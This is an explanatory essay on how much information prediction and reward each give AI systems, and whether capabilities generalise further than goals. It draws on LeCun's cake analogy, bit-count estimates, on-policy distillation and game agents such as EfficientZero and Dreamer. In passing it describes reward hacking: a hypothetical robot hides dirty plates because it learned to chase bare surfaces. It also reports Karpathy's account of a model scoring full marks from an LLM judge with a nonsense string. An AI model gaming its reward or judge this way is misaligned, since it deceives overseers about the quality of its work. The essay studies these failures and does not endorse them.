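# How much training signal shapes an AI system's world model, and how much shapes its goals

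## The argument and the terms it uses

A training signal is the feedback from which a machine-learning system learns. Most large AI systems learn from two different signals. The first comes from prediction. The system predicts a hidden or future part of its own input, such as the next word of a text or the next frame of a video, and the data provide the right answer. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. The second signal is reward, a number that a training process assigns to the system's behaviour to make that behaviour more or less likely. Training with reward on the system's own attempts is called reinforcement learning, or RL.

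Prediction gives a system feedback on nearly every word or pixel, while reward may arrive only once after thousands of steps. Some researchers conclude from this that AI systems will understand the world well but have badly specified goals. Their abilities would then generalise, meaning carry over correctly to situations unlike those in training, better than their goals would. This would be a safety problem because a robot that keeps its skill in an unfamiliar house but no longer pursues the intended goal can do more damage than one that has lost its skill too.

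### How each signal changes a network

For example, a neural network might control a household robot with a camera. The network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn camera images into predictions and movements. For most of the day, the robot watches video of the kitchen and predicts the next frame. When an elbow knocks a cup off the table, the network might predict that the cup will stay where it was, but the next frame shows it in the air. Training compares the predicted and actual frames pixel by pixel, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts every weight a little in that direction. Nobody has to label the video, and the correction is specific because the actual frame shows where the cup went. After enough video, the network develops internal features, called representations, that track cups, edges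 and falling, because these features improve its predictions.

Now the same robot spends ten minutes clearing up after dinner. It sends several thousand commands to its motors, and at the end its owner sometimes says "good". One complete attempt, from start to reward, is an episode. In the simplest RL methods, a "good" makes every action in the episode somewhat more likely, and silence makes every action somewhat less likely. A clever grip on a wet plate and a pointless detour round the table get the same push if they happen in the same episode. The grip gets a larger total push only over many evenings, because it appears more often in the episodes that end well. The word "good" also doesn't specify what the owner liked, which may have been the clean plates, the bare table or the robot's quietness.

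An essay on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast makes the same contrast with a language model, which reads and writes text in tokens (words or parts of words). In its example, an untrained model has to continue the words "The sky is". Under prediction, the training text continues with "blue", and a single update raises the probability of "blue" directly. Under reward, the model tries a token, such as "halcyon" or "serendipity", and learns only whether it was right. Finding "blue" this way takes something like 100,000 attempts, the size of the vocabulary. This is one reason developers begin with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model predicts the next token of a large body of text. A pretrained model already gets some answers right, and training with reward can then reinforce them.

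Feedback on nearly every step is a dense signal, and feedback that comes rarely or only at the end is a sparse one.

### Counting in bits

Researchers compare the two signals by counting bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. An outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a one-in-1,024 event carries 10 bits and a nearly certain event carries almost none. An untrained language model that assigns equal probability to 100,000 tokens therefore receives nearly 17 bits when training reveals the correct one.

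For a reward with only two possible values, the average information is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is now the probability of success. This never exceeds one bit. If the owner says "good" after half of all evenings, each evening delivers exactly one. If the owner says it after one evening in twenty, the average falls to about 0.29 bits, because silence was what anyone would have expected.

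Signal bandwidth is the maximum number of bits that a training signal can deliver per sample, per token or per unit of computation. A network may learn much less than its signal contains, and some of what it learns may be worthless.

### World models and goals

A world model is what a system has learned about how its environment works and what will follow from what. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, give a formal version for robots:

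*p*(*x*ₜ₊₁, …, *x*ₜ₊H | *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, …, *a*ₜ₊H₋₁, *l*).

Here *x* is the state of the scene, *a* is an action, *l* is an instruction in words, and H is the number of steps ahead. The expression is the probability of each possible future, given the present scene and a planned series of movements. In the kitchen, it would cover where the cup ends up if the arm pushes it to the left. Hou and colleagues note that people in robotics use the term "world model" loosely, and they don't apply it to a model that only generates plausible video. People discussing AI goals use the term more broadly than Hou and colleagues do, and include what a language model has learned from text.

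A real system comes close to the watching half of the imaginary robot. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) describes a network that Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers hid patches of each clip and had the network predict the missing parts as learned features instead of pixels, so that it did not have to predict unpredictable details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. They then froze this network and trained a second, smaller one on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm to predict how the features change when the arm moves. Neither stage used rewards or any record of whether the arm had succeeded at its task. The result was a world model that could forecast the effect of a movement but had no goal that would favour one movement over another.

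The system receives its goal from outside, as a photograph of how the scene should look at the end. At each step, it searches for a series of movements whose predicted result is as close as possible to the photograph, as measured in the learned features. It carries out the first movement, observes the scene again and makes a new plan. In simple reaching tests on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the system brought the gripper to within 4 centimetres of its target. To pick up an object and put it elsewhere, it also needed two photographs of intermediate stages.

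A goal is what a system's behaviour steers towards. In the older vocabulary of beliefs and desires, the world model holds the beliefs and the goal is the desire. Most systems do not store their goals in a form that anyone can readily inspect. After reinforcement learning, the goal, if there is one, is somewhere in the weights.

For that reason a goal differs from a reward. The trained network contains only what the updates left behind, and that may steer towards something that merely accompanied the reward. If the owner's praise always fell on evenings with bare surfaces, the robot may have learned to steer towards bare surfaces, and in a new house it may push the dirty plates into a cupboard. Teaching material often treats goal and reward as the same. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* describes the agent's goal as maximising its total reward, which is fine as a description of the problem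 the designers have set but may not describe what the trained network steers towards.

### Two meanings of "value"

Human values are the things people care about, such as honesty or the safety of their children. A value function is something else, a learned estimate of future reward from a given state:

V(*s*) = E[R | *s*],

the average total reward R of the attempts that pass through state *s*, counted from that point on. With the plates washed and only the pans left, the robot's estimate should be high. With a broken glass on the floor it should drop.

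With this estimate, training doesn't have to wait until the evening ends. The value of a state should equal the reward expected there plus the value of the next state (many methods shrink the later part slightly). Whenever the two sides differ, training can correct the estimate at once, so a sparse reward turns into feedback on every step. But all the information in that feedback about what the owner approves of still comes from the occasional "good", which the value function only spreads over the evening.

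A value function can also be perfectly accurate and still conflict with human values. If the owner praises a kitchen without opening the cupboards, an accurate value function assigns a high value to hiding dirty plates in them.

### The four steps

With these terms the argument takes four steps.

1. Prediction delivers far more bits than reward.
2. AI systems learn their world models by prediction and their goals by reward.
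3. What fewer bits have fixed generalises less reliably.
4. So capabilities generalise further than goals.

Capabilities here are what a system can do, which depends heavily on its world model. Different writers have defended different steps of the argument, and three questions are easy to confuse: how many bits a signal carries, what those bits are about, and how many it takes to specify a goal once the system has already learned a great deal.

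Step 1 is only about the quantity of training signal. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, compared that signal to a cake in which reward is only the cherry. For current language models, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

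Step 2 assigns one training signal to the world model and another to the goals. This division is clearest in systems designed to have it. LeCun proposes a machine with one module that predicts future states of the world, another that contains hard-wired drives, and a "critic", roughly a value function, that learns to predict what the drives will register. Even this design departs from step 2, because the basic drives are not learned. A single network trained first by prediction and then by reward has no such separation between modules. The robot that drops a wet plate and doesn't hear "good" may learn something about wet plates, and the video it watched may have included people showing what they like and dislike. Step 2 therefore has to be a claim about which signal most of the world model comes from and which signal most of the goals come from.

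The third step connects the number of bits to behaviour in new situations. One yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possible goals. Twenty answers can therefore single out one goal among about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) if each answer splits the remaining candidates evenly. Real answers rule out fewer goals, because many are predictable and many repeat what earlier ones established. If several goals remain, which one the network learns depends on something other than the reward, such as a tendency to learn whatever is simplest. The remaining goals all produce good behaviour in the old kitchen but lead to different behaviour in the new one.

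That reasoning is plausible, but it is an inference. The closest claim in the literature on bit counts is about abilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hypothesizes that because RL provides so little information per attempt, it can make a system very good at the tasks it trains on but not at others. Its example is DeepMind's game-playing agents, for which training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. If this is right, skills learned from reward should transfer poorly too, and step 4 would hold mainly for the capabilities that come from prediction.

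Step 4 claims only that capabilities generalise better than goals, so it could be true even if goals generalised fairly well. Some arguments for it do not depend on the first three steps, so a mistake in the bit counts would not affect them. *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* argue that the world pushes very different systems towards the same accurate ways of thinking but not towards any particular goal. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, argues that almost any training task, even a badly built one, teaches a system to be smarter, while only deliberate and precise feedback teaches it what people want.

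### The goal as a short pointer

The main counterargument is that reward carries few bits but a goal may not need many. By the time the owner first says "good", the robot has already learned from prediction to represent plates, dirt, tidiness and perhaps the owner's annoyance. Its goal could then be a short pointer to one of these, and by the arithmetic of step 3, twenty well-chosen answers would pick one concept out of a million. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) makes a similar argument. Developers often build a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to score behaviour and then supplies the reward, by adding one small component to a large pretrained network. The essay takes this as a sign that judging outcomes is easy compared with bringing them about. It also argues that human values come mostly "for free" with pretraining, because people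 write about them so much. The photographs in V-JEPA 2 illustrate such a pointer, since a single image is enough to set the arm's goal, thanks to features learned from a million hours of video. MIRI objects that nobody knows how to use reward to point a system at a particular thing in the world rather than at some shallow function of what it senses. In the kitchen example, the dispute is over whether a few "goods" would fix the robot's goal on a tidy room or on a camera image that looks like one.

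## LeCun's cake and the counting of bits

The best-known comparison between prediction and reward comes from Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), LeCun told the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2016 that intelligence is like a cake in which unsupervised learning is the sponge, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. Unsupervised learning finds patterns in unlabelled data. In supervised learning, people provide the right answer for each example, such as the word "dog" for a photograph of a dog.

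LeCun attached a number of bits to each layer. LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, gave these figures:

| Layer | Kind of learning | What the machine predicts | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | Reinforcement | One reward number, once in a while | A few bits for some samples |
| Icing | Supervised | A category or a few numbers for each input | 10 to 10,000 bits per sample |
| Sponge | Unsupervised or predictive | Any part of the input from any other part | Millions of bits per sample |

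A sample here is one training example or one attempt at a task. In February 2019, at a chip conference in San Francisco, LeCun changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised". He kept the figures but later reworded the heading above them. In 2017 he had asked how much information the machine needs to predict, and in LeCun (2019) he asked how much it receives during learning.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun explained how he counts bits. ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, so each label carries slightly under 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97). Training on video reveals the whole next stretch of a clip, which contains far more bits. Even one frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, takes about 1.6 million bits to store. LeCun did not treat all of these bits as equally good, and on one of the 2017 slides he warned, "But these are unreliable bits!"

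### What LeCun used the cake to argue

LeCun was discussing how to build capable machines. A large network has many weights to set, and he argued that the more information a network is trained to predict, the larger it can be. In support, he quoted the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who pointed out that a brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between nerve cells) but a human life lasts only about 10⁹ seconds. Setting that many connections in a lifetime would take about 10⁵ pieces of information per second, which Hinton thought could only come from the senses.

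*Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019) applies this to driving. Most people learn to drive in about 30 hours without causing an accident. A reinforcement learner with no world model would need millions of hours and many crashes, because its feedback carries so little information. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun described a road beside a cliff. A person knows from everyday physics that turning the wheel right will send the car over the edge. A system without that knowledge has to go over thousands of times before it learns not to. Knowledge of what the steering wheel does is part of a world model, and in LeCun's account it comes from watching the world.

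LeCun dealt with goals separately, elsewhere in the 2017 slides, where he proposed giving a machine an objective with two parts. One is a hard-wired safeguard that training cannot change, which he compared to an instinct. The other learns from human trainers to distinguish their actions from the machine's, and the machine tries to act so that the objective can no longer distinguish them. A recorded human action contains much more information than a "good" at the end of the evening, so in this design the machine does not get its goals from the cherry.

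LeCun later recommended using even less reward. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning with a world model. They would use reinforcement learning only when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome, to adjust the world model or the critic, which estimates future costs. Reward would therefore help correct both beliefs about the world and estimates of what is desirable. The cake analogy supports the claim that prediction provides more bits than reward, but LeCun never used it to claim that goals generalise worse than capabilities.

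### The count for language models

LeCun's figure of millions of bits comes from video. Text provides much less per prediction, according to calculations by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. If all tokens are equally likely, identifying one takes about 16 bits, which is the most a network can learn from one token at the start of pretraining. Once the network has learned how common each token is, the next one carries about 11 bits on average. Once it can also use the preceding text, the average falls to about 3 bits and stays there for most of pretraining.

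For reinforcement learning, the estimate starts from the length of an attempt. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. If the only feedback is whether the final answer is right, an attempt of 10,000 tokens provides at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. The Initiative guesses that an attempt at a long software task takes about a million tokens, which lowers the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token. The figure of 3 bits per token is 30,000 times the maximum for the mathematics problems and 3 million times the maximum for the software tasks.

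According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), attempts are still long, often running to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The essay also says that reinforcement learning uses hardware much less efficiently than pretraining, because the model has to write its attempt one token at a time. During pretraining the whole text already exists, so the hardware can process many tokens at once.

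In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described how training uses the single bit. He imagined a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, three of which reach the right answer. Training then reinforces everything in those three attempts, including the wrong turns. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". He still thought reinforcement learning was better than only training a model to imitate people, because it can find solutions that no person would have written down.

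An update of this kind changes billions of weights without containing far more than one bit. In the mathematics example, the model wrote the attempt itself, and the attempt determines which tokens the update affects. The reward determines only whether those tokens become more or less likely, and by how much.

### Bits per answer

The Oxford figures give information per token. The essay with the "The sky is" example ignores length and calculates how much a model learns from one answer, given the probability *p* that the model answers correctly. A labelled answer carries −log₂ *p* bits, while a pass/fail reward carries H(*p*) bits on average, where H is the entropy introduced earlier.

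| Probability of success | Labelled answer | Pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.00018 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 0.011 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.081 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

For an untrained model choosing among 100,000 tokens, the label is on average about 92,000 times as informative as the reward, because the model almost never picks the correct token. A success carries the full 16.6 bits, since it identifies the correct token, but the model would need about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

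In the last row reward seems to beat the label, but this comes from comparing two different averages. The formula −log₂ *p* gives the surprise only for the case in which the model's favoured answer turns out to be right. H(*p*) averages over the cases in which it is right and those in which it is wrong. If both columns are averaged in the same way, a label can never carry less than a reward, because it reveals whether the model was right and, if not, what it should have answered:

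H(label) = H(*p*) + (1 − *p*) × H(right answer, given that the model was wrong).

Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to one token and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 100,000 or so. The label then carries 0.47 + 0.1 × 16.6, or about 2.1 bits, while the reward carries 0.47 bits. If there are only two possible answers, the second term is zero, and the label and the reward are equally informative at every value of *p*.

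Even with this correction, a pass/fail reward is most informative when the model succeeds about half the time. The essay argues that most training happens far below that point, assuming that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes the same amount of computation. That assumption is doubtful, because scaling laws, which relate computation to performance, describe how a model's error falls. If equal amounts of computation cut the error rate tenfold, raising the success rate from 90% to 99% would take as much computation as raising it from 0 to 90%, and much of the training would happen where success is common.

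Developers can also choose where on this curve to train. Pretraining raises the success rate before the model receives any reward, and developers can make tasks harder as the model improves. A game-playing system that plays against a copy of itself wins about half its games at any skill level.

The amount of learning signal depends heavily on the choice of task. GRPO, a common method for training language models, compares the rewards from several attempts at each problem, typically eight or more. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* notes that the learning signal vanishes if all the attempts succeed or all fail. With eight independent attempts, this happens less than 1% of the time when the success rate is 50%, but 43% of the time when it is 90% and 92% of the time when it is 1%.

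### What the count leaves out

All of these figures are upper bounds, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges. It checks its pretraining figure against the size of GPT-4, assuming that the model has about 10¹² weights, which could store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that it trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That gives 3 bits of storage per token, which matches the estimate that pretraining delivers 3 bits per token.

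The match does not hold for other models. Patel made the same calculation for Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and got 0.07 bits of storage per token. If text delivers 3 bits per token, that network had to discard nearly all of them. But 0.07 bits is still 700 times the per-token maximum for a 10,000-token attempt with a pass/fail reward. The gap between the two signals is therefore smaller than their maximums suggest, but still large if a network fills most of its storage with what it learns.

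Some of the discarded bits were never worth learning. Without information about Bob, a model cannot reliably predict how "Bob's favourite colour is" will continue, however much it is trained. The answer still counts as several bits because it is unpredictable. Late in pretraining, a large part of the remaining 3 bits per token may be this kind of unpredictability.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the information in a dataset into what is random to a learner with limited computing power, such as a neural network, and what is structure, meaning patterns that the learner can find and use. The paper calls the amount of structure epiplexity. Formally, epiplexity is the information in the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, among the models that the learner has enough computing power to run.

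A rough way to measure epiplexity is to plot a network's prediction error during training and take the area between the curve and its final level. If the error averages 4 bits per token over training and ends at 3, the network has learned about 1 bit of structure per token. The remaining 3 bits are effectively random to this network. Photographs with shuffled pixels have high entropy, but their epiplexity is close to zero because the error of a network trained on them barely falls.

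This weakens the comparison between the sponge and the cherry most for video, where LeCun's figure is largest. Much of the information in a video frame is useless fine detail, and LeCun himself objects to models that have to predict all of it. He notes that when a simple network has to predict the pixels of an uncertain future, it produces a blurry average of everything that might happen.

In 2024 LeCun was still comparing data by raw volume. He calculated that a four-year-old has received about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes through the optic nerve, some 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text used to train a language model. This counts each token as a full 16 bits and each byte from the eye as a full 8, however predictable they are. By contrast, Finzi and colleagues find that pretraining on text transfers to other tasks more broadly than pretraining on images, and they use epiplexity, their measure of learnable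 structure, to help explain why. They add that more structure does not guarantee good performance on any particular new task, because the structure may be irrelevant to it. The same reservation applies to the claim that more bits make a world model generalise better.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, Go and shogi, is a harder case for measuring learning by counting bits. It started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing against itself. The rules fit into a short program, so by the classical definitions the training data contained very little information. But training produced a large network that played better than any human. Finzi and colleagues conclude that computation can create structure for a learner with limited computing power to find, even though a learner with unlimited computing power could have derived it all from the rules. AlphaZero also learned from more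 than the result of each game. It searched through possible continuations before each move, and the network learned to reproduce the search's move preferences.

Some bits are also more useful than others. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a hastily written comment on a discussion board, whose exact wording may carry many bits that hardly anyone needs. By contrast, the single bit recording whether a task succeeded is nearly always relevant to that task. Reward also applies to the model's own attempts, including mistakes that may never appear in any text. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu et al.) examines which information an agent that learns from reward should seek and which it should keep. Experiments that train only thirteen parameters suggest that a few relevant bits may be enough to change a model's behaviour considerably.

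### Making reward denser

The definition of reinforcement learning allows an agent to receive more than one number per attempt. DeepMind researchers answered LeCun's slide with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, to make the point that an agent can learn from many reward signals, as some of DeepMind's game agents do.

According to Synced, Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, showed the same picture at NIPS in 2017 and presented a method called Hindsight Experience Replay. If a robot tries to push a cup to the left and it ends up on the right, the usual reward is zero. Abbeel's method treats the attempt as a success at pushing the cup to the right, so every failure becomes a useful example. The robot learns much faster how to move a cup to a given place, but it learns nothing about where its owner wants the cup, because the method rewards it wherever the cup ends up.

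A value function turns a sparse reward into an estimate at every step, but it adds no information about what the reward was for. For a pass/fail reward, the estimate is just the probability of success. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to argue that a small number of a language model's neurons could in principle hold nearly all the information in the model's internal state about the coming reward, though this does not prove that models must work this way.

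A developer can also reward single steps of a task. *Select-to-Act* (2026) describes agents that follow instructions in natural language and normally get a reward only after completing a subtask. A small additional network learns from the agent's past experience to estimate the reward for each action. It works better when it is given the situation both before and after the action, because a subtask usually involves changing something, such as picking up an object. Like a value function, this network learns from the original sparse reward, so it cannot correct a reward that favours the wrong thing.

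*IAPO* (2026) measures how much each token in a language model's chain of reasoning contributes to reaching the correct answer. It uses conditional mutual information, the amount by which a token reduces uncertainty about the answer, given everything before it. The aim is to train models to reason in fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

Karpathy told Patel that step-by-step rewards have been hard to use more widely because partial solutions are hard to grade reliably. Checking a final answer is simple, but nobody has a simple rule for how much credit half a proof deserves. Many developers therefore use a second language model as a judge, and the model being trained learns to produce text that the judge wrongly scores highly. Karpathy recalled a run in which a model suddenly appeared to solve every mathematics problem perfectly. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh",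 a string that the judge had never seen and happened to give full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but he expected the model to learn another that works. By his estimate, such a judge may work for 10 or 20 steps of training, but not for 100 or 1,000. More feedback per attempt then gives the model more chances to learn the judge's mistakes.

**Written feedback.** A judge can also write comments instead of giving a score. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) compares the maximum information in each. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while a comment of 1,024 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 150,000, could carry up to about 17,600. Real comments carry far less because sensible English is predictable. At the 3 bits per token estimated for pretraining, a comment of that length would carry about 3,000 bits. Comments also have an advantage late in training, when most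 answers get the top score, because they can still distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one.

**Distillation.** The method with the clearest measurements uses a second model as a teacher. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own attempt and a stronger model then scores every token in it. In the notation of *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the score for token *y*ᵢ is

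*A*ᵢ = log [π_t(*y*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ) / π_θ(*y*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ)],

where *s*ᵢ is the text so far, π_t is the probability that the teacher gives to the token and π_θ the probability that the student gave to it. If the student gave a token 50% and the teacher gives it only 5%, the score is negative and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher finds the token more likely than the student did, the score is positive.

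Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares this to learning chess with a coach who grades every move, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning reveals only who won. In one example, the student was asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher gave the worst scores to the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the final wrong answer, which followed naturally from what the student had already written.

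The lab then compared the two signals directly. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with ordinary reinforcement learning, which took 70 steps, and then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached the same level in fewer than 10 steps, using 1–2% of the computation.

Thinking Machines also cites a comparison by Alibaba's Qwen3 team. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score on AIME problems from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation raised the same model's score to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

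These savings are large, but much smaller than the difference in bits. A thousand-token attempt with a score on every token carries up to a thousand times as many scores as one with a single pass or fail, but the number of training steps fell only by a factor of 7 to 10. Part of the saving in computation had other causes, such as shorter attempts. The comparison also leaves out the computation used to produce the teacher, which had already found a good strategy by trial and error. Thinking Machines suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation on this search, and that passing on a strategy takes little once it has been found.

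Another experiment by Thinking Machines bears more directly on the division between world models and goals. The researchers took a model that already followed instructions well and trained it further on a mixture of the company's internal documents and ordinary conversations. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. They then trained it on ordinary conversations unrelated to the documents, using the original model as its teacher. Its instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and its score on company questions rose to 41%.

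Following instructions is closer to a goal than to a fact about the world, and here the model relearned it from feedback on every token. A dense signal can therefore shape behaviour as well as knowledge, but it can only pass on behaviour the teacher already has. The teacher was the original model, which had learned to follow instructions through reinforcement learning, so any mistake in its goals could pass to the student just as efficiently.

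By October 2026 this kind of distillation had become a standard part of training language models after pretraining, according to *DIAL-OPD* (2026), but researchers had begun to doubt that the student uses all of the feedback. The teacher usually scores only the token the student chose, which gives a noisy estimate of how much the two models disagree. *DIAL-OPD* argues that a small student cannot absorb all these signals and may learn more from a selection. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), from researchers at Apple, found that the teacher's guidance is much better on attempts that end in a wrong answer, and that its scores tend to become noise when the student is already right.

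*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) sorted the student's attempts by whether the teacher's scores contained noisy signals, then trained one student on all the attempts, one on only those with noisy scores, and one on only those without. All three reached about the same performance after a similar number of steps. If most of the improvement came from the detailed content of the scores, the student trained only on attempts with noisy scores should have fallen behind. The paper attributes most of the improvement to training that suppresses tokens to which the student itself assigned low probability. A method that does this without a teacher also improved reasoning substantially.

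## Game agents trained to predict as well as to score

The effects of prediction and reward are hard to separate in a language model because pretraining teaches it so much before it receives any reward. Game-playing agents allow a cleaner test because many start with random weights and the game supplies the reward as points. Researchers can train one agent on points alone and another on points plus some form of prediction, then compare their sample complexity, meaning the amount of experience each needs to reach a given level of performance.

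### Extra tasks for a maze player

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, made this comparison with a DeepMind agent called UNREAL. It played Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional levels that the agent sees in first person. In a typical maze it earned 1 point for picking up an apple and 10 for reaching the exit. The baseline was A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method of the time, which learned only from these points. UNREAL used the same method with three additional tasks:

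- It learned which actions would most change the pixels in each cell of a 20-by-20 grid laid over the screen.
- It looked at three consecutive frames and predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Most rewards are zero, so the researchers drew half of the examples from moments when the agent did score.
- It went over its recent experience again to improve its value function.

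These tasks used only the frames and points the game already provided. They affected the agent's moves only by shaping the internal features shared with the part of the network that chose moves.

Across 13 levels, the baseline averaged 54% of an expert human's score and UNREAL averaged 87%. UNREAL also reached the baseline's best score in about a tenth of the steps, and in an eighteenth of the steps on one maze.

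The pixel-control task gives the agent an invented reward for changing the picture, so it is not pure prediction. On three of the levels, Jaderberg and colleagues added simpler tasks to the A3C baseline instead. Adding reconstruction of the screen image made the agent learn faster at first but finish with a lower score than plain A3C. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better, and learning to control the changes worked best. A frame contains over 21,000 numbers and the control grid only 400 cells, so the task with the most detailed target did worst. The researchers suspected that reconstruction focused the network on scenery rather than on the objects that bring points, which are rarely in view.

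### A planner that learns what comes next

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces EfficientZero, a system that builds on DeepMind's MuZero. MuZero plans by searching through possible moves inside a learned model of the game. Training corrects that model only through its errors in predicting rewards, values and the search's move preferences, so nothing directly requires it to predict the next screen.

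Ye and colleagues argue that such corrections are too thin when experience is limited. A reward is a single number and often a rare one. The value estimates are noisy because they depend partly on the agent's own earlier estimates. EfficientZero therefore adds a self-supervised target. One network, *h*, turns the screen *o* into an internal state, and another, *g*, predicts the next state from the current one and the action *a*. Training pulls the prediction towards the encoding of the screen that actually follows:

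*g*(*h*(*o*ₜ), *a*ₜ) ≈ *h*(*o*ₜ₊₁).

The right-hand side contains at least a few hundred numbers, so every step of play now corrects the model in detail. Training repeats this for predictions up to five steps ahead.

The test allowed about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. EfficientZero contains two other improvements to MuZero, and the researchers removed each of the three in turn. In the scores below, 0% is the level of random play and 100% is the level of a person who has had two hours to get used to the game.

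| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete EfficientZero | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| Without the self-supervised target | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| Predicting each reward separately instead of their running total | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| Without a correction for outdated experience | 147% | 83.6% |

Removing the self-supervised target lowered scores the most. DQN, an earlier agent that learned from points without a model of the game, scored a mean of 220% and a median of 96% on the same games after about 925 hours of play on each, which is 500 times as much experience.

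Ye and colleagues then trained a separate network to turn the agent's internal states back into pictures. The network could recover the current screen whether or not the agent had been trained with the self-supervised target, but it could recover predicted future screens only when the agent had been trained with it. Without the target, the predicted states had drifted away from the ones the agent used for real screens, so its search relied on poor forecasts.

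EfficientZero's gains varied by game. In Breakout, it scored 414 points, compared with 48 for the researchers' version of MuZero. In Private Eye, where points are rare, it scored 97, while the human player scored nearly 70,000. Predicting the screen does little to help an agent that rarely gets information about which actions earn points.

This is good evidence that reward alone trains a world model slowly, but not that reward specifies goals badly. The researchers graded each agent by the same score it had trained on, and that test cannot show whether an agent has learned the wrong goal.

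### Learning from recordings

The Dreamer agents rely even more on prediction. They learn a world model and then practise by reinforcement learning on experience imagined with it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes a version that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, within 100 million steps of play. The researchers tested which signal its features depended on. In one test they stopped the reward and value errors from shaping the features, and in another they stopped the image reconstruction errors from doing so. The agent depended mainly on reconstruction, even though the same kind of task had lowered A3C's final scores in the mazes.

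That agent still had to play the game to learn. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to get diamonds without playing at all. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, in three stages:

1. A large network learned to predict the next frames of the video from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
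2. The researchers added small output networks that learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe. Each reward was a yes or no, taken from a log of events in the recordings.
3. The agent practised inside the world model. The reward network scored its imagined attempts, and only the small networks for choosing actions and estimating value changed.

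Most of the world model could come from video without any record of the players' actions. Hafner and colleagues repeated the first stage with all the video but only 100 hours of recorded actions. The full set of action records improved the model's predictions over having none, and 100 hours gave 85% of that improvement on a measure of pixel accuracy and 100% on a measure of visual structure. With 10 hours, the figures were 53% and 75%. In another experiment, the model was given actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, while the game's two other worlds, which look very different, appeared only in unlabelled video. It still got 76% and 80% of the improvement in those worlds, so what it had learned about the controls carried over to places for which its training included no recorded actions.

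An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to get a diamond. Hafner and colleagues ran each agent for 1,000 one-hour episodes in new, randomly generated worlds:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, starting from random weights | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
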